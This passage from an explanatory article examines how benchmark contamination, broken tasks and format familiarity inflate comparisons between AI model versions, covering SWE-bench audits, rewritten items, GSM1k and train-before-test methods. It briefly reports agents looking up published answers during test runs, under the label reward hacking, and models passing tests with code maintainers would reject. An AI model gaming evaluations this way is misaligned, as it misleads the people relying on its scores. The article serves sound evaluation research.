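One was that many tasks were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required a specific function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task description left out. About 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%.

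The other was exposure. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. GPT-5.2 could have learned this from public release notes without any exposure to the test. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose over the whole six months. This doesn't show that exposure caused the rise, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by inference, and earlier models may have solved some too.

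OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5 could see the reference solution, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

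This is strong evidence that all three were trained on some of the material. But OpenAI published only examples, without counting the affected tasks or estimating how many points the exposure had added. Its evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder leaks and no model had reproduced a complete solution word for word. But the copyleft licences do not seem to have kept the tasks out of training altogether. Ganhotra quotes a note in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, two months later, that laboratories had seen "evidence of memorization" on the public tasks. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote.

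The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this rise may be due to scaffolds. A score table on Wombatech attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own scaffold, and gives 59.1% as the best result in Scale AI's standard scaffold in June 2026. Agents can also look up published answers during a run. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that some models' scores on SWE-bench Pro fell sharply when testers restricted access to those answers.

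OpenAI audited the public tasks and withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026 (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and the count was 249 in a separate review with five engineers per task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

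Of these faults, overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions can lower a score by making good solutions fail, while tests that check too little can raise it by letting incomplete solutions pass. The agents identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 4% of all the tasks, and the engineers did so in 9%. A model that failed every task with one of the other faults could score at most about 75% to 77%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks that reviewers considered unfair. It may have guessed, remembered or looked up what the tests required.

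Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders can't rescore old results without the broken tasks. He proposes that every published ranking come with an audit trail listing the faults found, the unstated details that the tests require and the checks for leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner part of the test. According to Morph, Scale AI released a second edition with 642 validated public tasks in September 2026. A tester can't directly compare a new model version's score on that edition with an old version's score on the first.

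### Whether private tests stay useful for longer

Keeping a test private takes effort, and a study of 60 language-model benchmarks seems to suggest that it makes little difference. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined the benchmarks for saturation, meaning that the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, and no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks.

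Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a large difference. At the overall rate, about two of the four would be saturated. If privacy halved that rate, about one would be, and chance could easily produce a difference of one benchmark.

The saturation index is also a poor test of whether private items prevent exposure from inflating scores, because it only measures how closely the top scores bunch together. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It is 1 when the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. It would fall if one leading developer trained on the test and its model pulled ahead, and it would rise if all five models really mastered a private test.

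The result also depends on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of items with its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, so a 400-item test counts as having 20 items. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-best 85%, the index is 0.79, which they class as high. Using all 400 items, it would be 0.01, at the bottom of their "low" range. When they used the full number of items for every benchmark, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same class.

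Akhtar and colleagues have better support for their warning that secrecy alone doesn't keep a test useful. Models can improve until a private test no longer separates them, and developers can train on similar tasks without seeing its items. The researchers recommend larger tests and hidden subsets that change over time. Holding items back is still worthwhile when comparing two versions because it limits item exposure, which the study did not measure separately.

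### The invented team looks for leaks

The team has no reserve, so it runs a completion test on the 400 items from its second scoring. It gives each version the first half of every item and asks for the rest. Version A completes none, while version B completes 12 word for word, including numbers it could hardly have guessed.

Version B answered all 12 correctly with prompt P2. Marking them wrong lowers its score from 72% to 69% and the gain over version A with P1 from 12 points to 9. But version A, whose answers showed no sign of leakage on these items, solved seven of them, so version B could probably have solved many of them without the leak. Leaving the 12 items out for both versions gives 60% for A and 71% for B, a gain of about 11 points.

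The team keeps the 12-point figure for now and records item exposure as unresolved. The 12 recited items probably account for about one point of the gain, but version B may have been trained on many others that it did not recite.

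## Rewriting items and reading the drop in score

Version B in the invented example may have learned many more items than the 12 it recited. The team can measure how much remembered answers add to the score by rewriting the items so that those answers are no longer correct. Psychologists use alternate forms of a test for much the same purpose.

### From new wording to a new standard

A rewrite can change the original item a little or a lot. The original warehouse question is "A warehouse holds 240 boxes and ships 35 a day. After how many full days are fewer than 100 left?", and its answer is 5. The table shows four rewrites of it, starting with the lightest.

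| Rewrite | The new question | Answer | What a drop in score can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | A depot starts with 240 boxes and sends out 35 a day. Which day is the first to end with fewer than 100? | 5 | Dependence on the exact text |
| New names and numbers | A bakery stores 400 loaves and sells 45 a day. After how many full days are fewer than 130 left? | 7 | A remembered answer |
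| Changed requirement | A warehouse holds 240 boxes and ships 35 a day. After how many full days are 100 or fewer left? | 4 | A remembered solution that ignores the new condition |
| Freshly written matched item | A theatre has sold 130 tickets and sells 20 more a day. It adds a second show when sales pass 250. After how many full days is that? | 7 | Any advantage tied to the old items |

A tester can also keep the item and change the standard of success. They could replace a program that looks for a 5 with a warehouse manager who judges whether the reply and its working are good enough to plan deliveries from. If the score drops under this standard, the version may have learned to pass the program's check without doing the whole job.

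Even a light rewrite can accidentally change the answer. "How many full days pass before fewer than 100 boxes are left?" sounds like the original, but a careful reader could answer 4, because the stock falls below 100 during the fifth day. The simplest safeguard is to have somebody solve each rewritten item without seeing the answer key, and to repair or discard the item if their answer differs from the key.

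New numbers can change the difficulty. In the original, 140 boxes must be removed, and 140 divided by 35 is exactly 4. Answering 4 is wrong, because exactly 100 boxes would remain. The bakery question keeps this trap, since 270 divided by 45 is exactly 6. With a threshold of 120 loaves, the division would give about 6.2, and rounding up would give the correct answer of 7, which would remove the trap. A template for generating variants by program has to include conditions that keep the trap. It should also exclude variants with the same answer as the original, because a model that has memorized the answer 5 would still get them right.

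When a requirement changes, the scoring rule must change too. For a programming task, the tester can check that the old reference solution fails the new tests and the new one passes. The tester can also read the wrong answers. A version that replies 5 to the changed warehouse question may be repeating the old answer, or it may have overlooked "or fewer". If version B gives old answers much more often than version A does, memory becomes the more likely explanation.

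Newly written items need the most checking because a new writer can change the length, vocabulary and number of steps all at once.

### Subtracting the added difficulty

When a version does worse on fresh items than on public ones, the fresh items may just be harder. A version that had never seen the public items would then lose points as well. Running both versions on both sets allows the tester to subtract this effect:

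difference in differences = (new version's score on old items − its score on fresh items) − (old version's score on old items − its score on fresh items)

The result also equals how much smaller the gain between versions is on the fresh items than on the old ones. A team that only wants to know the gain can therefore run both versions on just the fresh items. It needs both sets only to find out how much of the earlier gain depended on the old items.

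Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, tried this on a leak they had created. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, until it had memorised 200 public science questions. Then they tested both the trained model and the original on those questions and on 100 fresh ones.

| | Memorised items | Fresh items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the items | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Clean base model | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

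The clean model had not memorised the 200 questions, so its drop of 0.10 is an estimate of how much harder the fresh ones were. Subtracting it from 0.26 leaves 0.16 as the estimated effect of memorisation. With so few questions, that estimate has a standard error of up to about 0.07, so the true effect could be from close to zero to about 0.3.

The estimate of memorisation also depends on the reference model. Apartsin and Aperstein ran the much stronger GPT-4o-mini on the same questions, and its score dropped by only 0.035. Using it as the reference would attribute about 0.22 of the memorising model's drop to memorisation, instead of 0.16. The base model is the better choice here because it differs from the memorising model only in the extra training.

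The subtraction assumes that harder items would lower both versions' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when the scores are far apart. Suppose neither version has seen any of the items before, and the fresh items cut each version's odds of a correct answer by a third. A version that scored 60% on the old items had odds of 3 to 2, which become even, so its score falls 10 points to 50%. A version that scored 90% had odds of 9 to 1, which become 6 to 1, so its score falls about 4 points to 86%. If the newer version is the one at 90%, the calculation could miss an exposure effect of about 6 points. Testers can check whether this matters by repeating the calculation with odds instead of points.

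### GSM1k and three checks on difficulty

In the best-documented attempt to write matched items, Zhang, Da and colleagues built GSM1k, a private counterpart to the public GSM8K set of school mathematics problems. They describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K examples and had to write a new problem with a given number of steps. Other people then solved the 2,108 problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded every problem on which the answers disagreed, a third of the total. After a further quality audit, they cut the set to 1,205 problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

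The researchers then checked in three ways whether the two sets were equally hard:

- **Spotting the new problem.** Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, 19 people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- **Solving against the clock.** Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- **Models known to be clean.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B trained only on text from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, so they can't have seen it. Their scores on the two sets were nearly the same.

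Each check has a weakness. The timed test involved so few people that its result is compatible with people solving anywhere from about a tenth fewer of the new problems than the old ones to a quarter more. Problems that are equally hard for people also may not be equally hard for a model. The two old models solved so few problems of either kind that a difference in difficulty would have been hard to see. In the main results, the leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, did about equally well on both sets, which also suggests that the sets are similarly hard. These models had probably been trained on GSM8K problems, so they were not a clean reference. But to hide a large difference in difficulty, memory of the old problems or spare ability on the new ones would have had to offset it almost exactly in every one of these models. Together, the three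 checks make a large difference in difficulty unlikely.

Other models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%, including almost every size and release in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems tended to drop more (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised the set. They could still solve new problems, though. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but solved more than half of them.

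Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. A small drop therefore shows only that exposure added little to the score, and the version's training data may still have included the problems.

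Memorization can also make public scores understate progress. If an old version needed its memory of the items to answer them and a new version doesn't, the old version's score drops more on fresh items, and the difference in differences (the new version's drop minus the old version's) is negative.

### GSM-Symbolic and the argument about its statistics

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is expensive. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used a cheaper method. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and automatically generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, giving 50 tests of 100 questions.

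The researchers used a program to confirm that the original values satisfied each template's conditions and produced the original answer. People also read ten variants per template. After running the models, the researchers reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, since the question itself might be at fault.

For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the variants. Changing only the names had little effect on the average, while changing the numbers lowered it. Scores also varied between sets of variants, with more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets and about 15 between Phi-3.5-mini's. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions might have been in the training data. They also drew a much broader conclusion, that current language models were not capable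 of genuine logical reasoning.

The spread in scores between sets is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) examines the paper's methods as part of a wider case for basic statistical analysis of model tests. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any given question, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. Across 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart by chance. The actual gap should be smaller, because some questions are easy every time and others hard every time, but gaps of 12 to 15 points are not surprising.

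The result for 21 of 25 models also looks stronger than it is, because all 25 answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would do better on them, and the number of models that did would add little evidence.

A later re-analysis of 20 open models, which allowed for differences between questions, found a statistically significant change in only eight of them with the original prompt format. It also found that the numbers in the main set of variants tended to be larger than in the original questions, which is some evidence that the originals were easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen ranges close to the original ones and checked that the models' arithmetic remained accurate within them. Even so, slightly harder calculations may explain part of a drop of a few points. Problems had been removed from GSM1k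 to avoid such a mismatch in difficulty.

The largest drops in the paper, of up to 65%, came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. One question about counting kiwis adds that "five of them were a bit smaller than average", and several models subtracted the five. This is a real weakness, but it is poor evidence of item exposure, because the clause adds a difficulty that the original question did not have. A model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake.

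### MaxxBench and changed programming tasks

A newer test changes what a task requires. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in October 2026, modifies 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. It changes the requirements or the starting code, for instance by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun of this comparison with two models in one scaffold:

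| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Score on the modified tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Points lost | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The researchers interpret the drops as a sign that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks. The modified tasks could also be harder, because any added requirement is another chance to fail. If each model missed the new requirement in 18% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the models would score about 62% and 69% even with no memory of the original tasks, very close to their real scores.

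Comparing the two models doesn't show what caused the drop. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 2.5 points more than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is well within the noise on 89 tasks. Nearly all of the drop was common to both models, so either the new tasks were harder or both models were fitted to the old ones to a similar degree.

The tasks' origin makes heavy exposure somewhat less likely. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's developers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects involved. Models therefore couldn't have learned the solutions from the projects' own code, although material about the tasks could have reached training data after DeepSWE was released.

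A model whose training ended before DeepSWE's release would give better evidence, if it could solve a fair share of the tasks. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, would be a useful second reference for comparing versions. The failed attempts could also help, because a program that still follows the old requirement is much more suspicious than a buggy attempt at the new one.

### Reworded copies in the training data

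Training data can contain an item's content in different words, either because somebody rephrased it or because two people thought of the same problem independently. Researchers call this soft contamination. A filter that searches for matching runs of words will miss such copies. A light rewrite of the item will miss them too, because the model has already practised the same problem in other wordings.

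Such copies are common in the training data of Olmo 3, which outsiders can easily examine because the model's developers publish it. Researchers searched the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the main training data for text close in meaning to test items, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition programming problems.

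They then measured how such copies affect a score. MuSR is a benchmark of reasoning problems set in long stories, and the researchers had found no copies of it in Olmo 3's data. They trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples each. In a second run, they replaced 500 of the examples with rewritten versions of items from one half of MuSR. The table shows how much higher each model scored after the second run than after the first.

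| Model | Half with rewritten copies in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Most of the gain carried over to items whose copies the models had never seen. But Olmo 3's score on a different benchmark of detective stories did not change, so the training apparently taught it to handle MuSR's type of problem without making it better at solving mysteries in general.

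The effect depends on the benchmark. Training on reworded copies of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, barely helped Olmo 3, and one combination of changes made it perform worse. A team therefore can't assume the same correction for soft contamination will work on every benchmark.

The results on MuSR's other half are more troubling for anyone comparing versions. Fresh items of the same type remove the extra advantage on items with copies in the training data, which was about 3 to 6 points here, but not the 10 or 11 points that come from practice with the type. Similarly, in the *CoEval* experiment, training on 200 questions also raised the small model's score on fresh questions from 0.53 to 0.74. Fresh items measure item exposure well, but an evaluator needs another control for format familiarity.

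### Asking maintainers instead of running tests

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported how scores on SWE-bench Verified change when people apply the standard of real software work. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, expect more from a change than passing the benchmark's tests. They also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the code working.

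METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were stricter or less consistent than the original ones.

The human changes serve as a baseline, as a clean reference model does for rewritten items, but subtracting their drop from the models' drop would be misleading. The human changes fell 32 points, from 100% under the tests to 68% under review, and the models' changes fell 34.9 points on average. Because the models started from little more than half, they lost a much larger share of their successes. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24.2 points lower with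 maintainers than with the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The new standard also changes the estimate of progress between versions. The automatic score overstated the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly moved. Many tasks had gone from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. The score then understated the gain from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the number passing rose only to 63 and most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

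Over the whole period, scores on the automatic tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 5.5). METR treats this as weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only record-setting models are counted. Unlike a human developer, the models had a single attempt and no feedback. Better prompts might fix many of the complaints about style, so the gap does not measure what the models are unable to do.

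Some newer benchmarks include this standard. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers write the criteria for accepting a change, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Scores fell by very different amounts between editions 1.1 and 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% to 45.5%, and SWE-2 from 50.0% to 23.9%.

The difference in differences is 17 points, but not all of it should be attributed to SWE-2's fit to the older edition, because the new tasks are harder by design. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Two models that score similarly on small tasks can score very differently on large ones. The method works only when the new items are designed to be as hard as the old ones and someone has checked that they are.

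### The invented team writes fresh items

The team pays writers to produce 400 fresh items. Each one matches a public item from the second scoring in its number of steps, the size of its answer and any trap it contains. A second group solves them without the answer key, and the team replaces those on which the answers disagree. It then fills the four cells again:

| | Old prompt (P1) | New prompt (P2) | Gain from the new prompt |
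|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 58 | 61 | 3 |
| Version B | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Gain from the new version | 2 | 5 | |

On the public items, version A had scored 60% and 63% with the two prompts, and version B 66% and 72%. With either prompt, version A therefore drops by 2 points and version B by 6. The team takes version A's 2-point drop as the added difficulty of the fresh items, and attributes the other 4 points of version B's drop to item exposure or some other fit to the old items. Those 4 points are more than the one point the team had traced to the 12 recited items, as would be expected if version B had also learned items it did not recite.

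Version A may have benefited from exposure too, in which case the rewritten items being harder explains only part of its drop. This would not affect the comparison, because the 4 points measure how much more version B benefited than version A. The gap between the versions' scores is also too small to change the result much, since using odds instead of points changes the 4 to 4.3.

Chance is a bigger worry. If the four scores were independent, the difference in differences would have a standard error of 4.8 points. The actual standard error is smaller because the scores share items, but an estimate of 4 points is still uncertain. Getting the same estimate with both prompts adds little reassurance, since the items were the same.

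The gain from version A with P1 to version B with P2 has fallen from 12 points to 8. Averaged over both orders, the prompt's share remains 4.5 points, while the model's share has dropped from 7.5 to 3.5. Some of those 3.5 points could still come from format familiarity.

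## Giving every version the same practice before the test

Fresh items removed the points that version B gained from the old items, but not any it may have gained from practice with the same type of task. That practice helps B equally on old and fresh items, so its effect cancels out in the difference in differences.

Developers often train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark while trying to avoid its items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from the benchmarks used for testing, including Terminal-Bench. Such a check can find copied and reworded items, but it can't show that the model is new to that type of task.

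In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean preparing a model for the kind of task a test contains, which they don't regard as cheating. The term also covers less direct preparation, such as adding question-and-answer examples to the main training data or choosing the mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They propose giving every model the same practice before the test, because outsiders can neither prevent such training nor reliably detect it. Later papers call this method "train-before-test".

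### The same questions in two formats

Changing only the format of a test can create a lead for newer models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed this with ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Testers usually score both with cloze scoring, which checks which of the four answers the model rates as the likeliest continuation of the question, without showing it the options. Scored this way, models from after November 2023 did no better than earlier models trained with the same amount of computing.

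When the researchers then listed the four options in the prompt and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Remembering the questions should have helped in both formats, so memory is a poor explanation for a lead that appears in only one. On MMLU, which normally asks for a letter, the newer models' lead almost disappeared under cloze scoring, so they were better at multiple choice but did not clearly know more.

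*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also found that multiple choice is the least informative format for small models early in training, and notes that these models have not yet learned the format.

### How to give equal practice

The procedure needs versions that the testers can train:

1. Collect practice tasks of the same type as the test, and remove any that copy or closely resemble its items. Match the details of the format, such as the number of answer options.
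2. Set aside some practice tasks for checking progress.
3. Train a copy of each version on the same tasks, with the same number of passes through them. Try the same few learning rates (the size of each training step) for each version, and keep the one that does best on the tasks set aside.
4. Continue until more practice no longer raises either version's score.
5. Score both versions on held-out items, before and after practice.

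The gap that remains after practice is the gain with equal practice, and the amount it shrank is an estimate of how much format familiarity contributed to the original gap. Step 4 matters because the versions start with different amounts of practice, and giving both the same additional practice makes them equal only if the better-prepared version has little left to learn from it.

If a version's score falls after practice, that is a sign that the training failed, not that the version is less capable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw scores fall in several models, including Llama 3 8B, and repeated the training with a smaller learning rate.

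### Older and newer models at equal compute

The main study covered 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For multiple choice, each model was trained on about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for mathematics, on about 600,000 problems. Each model went through its practice set three times.

Newer models often use more computing power in training, which the researchers call compute. To compare models at equal compute, they fitted this equation to the scores:

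accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + noise

Here r is the score from guessing, and C is the training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word pieces in the training data. Models only guess below the threshold c, and above it their accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

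| Benchmark | Gap before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

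The newer models led on every benchmark before practice. Afterwards, only the gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 were still statistically significant.

Results on GPQA and MuSR show why using unseen items is not enough. The organisers of a public ranking chose both benchmarks because they considered them unlikely to have leaked, since GPQA's owners restrict access to its questions and MuSR was recent. The newer models still led on both. Their lead was small in points, but relative to the gap between the best and worst models, it was about as large as on MMLU. The lead disappeared once all the models had been given the same practice.

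The practice was probably a poor match for MMLU Pro, because MMLU Pro questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the gap after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

The researchers also checked the method on a difference they had created. They trained some of the older models on the practice data for one pass, after which those models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than copies without that practice. Further practice for both groups reduced each gap to 0.6 points. In another check, they gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates, which changed the MMLU result by about one point.

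Newer models may still have been more capable despite these results, because the equation removes whatever a model gained from extra compute, and somebody comparing two versions usually wants to count that gain. After equal practice, newer models no longer appeared to have got much more out of the same compute.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models score no better than guessing, but scores rise sharply above a certain model size. Researchers call this emergence. In a comparison of model versions, such a jump looks like a new ability.

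Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that part of the jump depends on practice. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of training compute, roughly what the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model used. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the level of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Scores also rose more steadily with compute after practice, with a straight-line fit against log compute explaining 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

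The sharp rise on MMLU remained under a score that gives credit for moving closer to the right answer, although other researchers had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no such credit. If an old version scores no better than guessing and a new one scores well above that, the tester should therefore give the old version some practice before reporting a new ability.

### Agreement between benchmarks

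If practice removes an accidental advantage, model rankings should be more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 trained models.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before practice and 88% after it. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

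Agreement alone doesn't prove the new rankings are right, because practice could also have erased real strengths in particular subjects. This concern has some support from *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), which found that fine-tuning could overwrite or make up for differences from the main training, so scores after fine-tuning had no clear relation to how well the models had predicted text before it.

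Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for base models. Rankings by how well the models predicted new text before any practice agreed well with benchmark rankings after practice, with an average tau of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), four base models kept the same order on SWE-bench Verified after training on the same 70,000 examples. With only four models, that would happen by chance one time in 24.

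The models in the ranking study also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Benchmarks are more likely to produce the same ranking for models that differ this much in size than for two neighbouring versions, so the improvement may be smaller in a typical version comparison.

### Practice with one labelled example

Practice data can be hard to find, and the choice of data affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A team that uses only one practice set could therefore unintentionally favour one version.

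Their alternative needs one question with a known answer:

1. The model writes 32 answers to that question. A program rewards the correct ones, and training makes such answers more likely. This repeats many times and teaches the model what the task requires.
2. The model writes 32 answers to each test question, without access to the answer key. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every answer that matches it.
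3. The testers score the trained model in the usual way.

If version A answers the warehouse question with "5" in 18 of 32 attempts, "4" in nine and something else in five, the program rewards the 18 attempts that gave the most common answer. This works when the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. Otherwise, the training reinforces the wrong answer.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and to models that other researchers had made by training it further. These fine-tuned models' published scores averaged 27 points higher than the base model's. After all the models had practised, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. Some of the original 27 points may reflect differences in test settings, because the published scores came from several papers.

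DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on answers from a much stronger model, which may have taught it something that practice on the test questions could not. This exception also shows that the method doesn't make all models score the same.

Wang and Heckel checked whether practising on test questions without the answers inflates scores on those questions. They split MATH500 in half, let models practise on 250 questions, and scored them on both halves. Models scored only slightly higher on the practised half. Changing the single labelled example moved the score by less than one point.

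The problem is more serious if the test questions leaked into the model's original training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found evidence that the training data for Qwen2.5 models included widely used mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500. Practice may therefore have helped the base model recall answers as well as work them out, and splitting the questions can't reveal this if both halves had leaked. Results with a Llama model offer some reassurance, since the fine-tuned version's lead on MATH-500 fell from 49.4 points to 5.8 after practice. Testers can avoid the problem by using new questions for both practice and scoring.

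In one trial, practice with a small model took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while supervised practice took 32 times as long. The method doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs can look quite different, so a majority vote means little. It can also lead a model to give the same answer to almost every question. When Wang and Heckel left out the first step on a test of medical diagnosis, one model answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Testers should check the spread of answers as well as the score.

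### Whether practice teaches the ability itself

An older version may catch up because it learned something new from the practice. In that case, the original gap was a real difference in ability, and giving every version the same practice has hidden it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to think about the distinction. They describe training as eliciting an ability if the model already had it but didn't show it, and as teaching if the model lacked it. Their measure adds up, over all the practice examples, how much worse the model predicted each answer before training on it than the finished model predicts answers to new questions:

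excess description length = sum of (loss on each example when first seen − final average loss on new examples)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The total estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed from practice. In simplified cases, a model learns a format within the first few practice examples but needs many more to learn a new ability.

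*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which supports the idea that a little training can reveal a lot. *Task Contamination* (2023) found that two early chat models outperformed the model they were built from on tasks that had only a few examples in their training data.

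A tester can plot each version's score against the number of practice examples. A quick rise that soon levels off suggests that the examples helped the version learn the format or use an ability it already had, while a long climb suggests that it is learning the task itself from the examples.

The evidence that format familiarity explains the newer models' lead is stronger on MMLU than on GSM8K. The multiple-choice practice contained little of the knowledge that MMLU tests, and the lead had almost disappeared under cloze scoring without any practice. For GSM8K, the practice consisted of 600,000 mathematics problems, so the older models may have caught up by learning to solve such problems, as the newer ones had probably done earlier. The one-example method is less open to this objection because it gives the model only one correct answer, although the model may still improve by practising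 its own reasoning.

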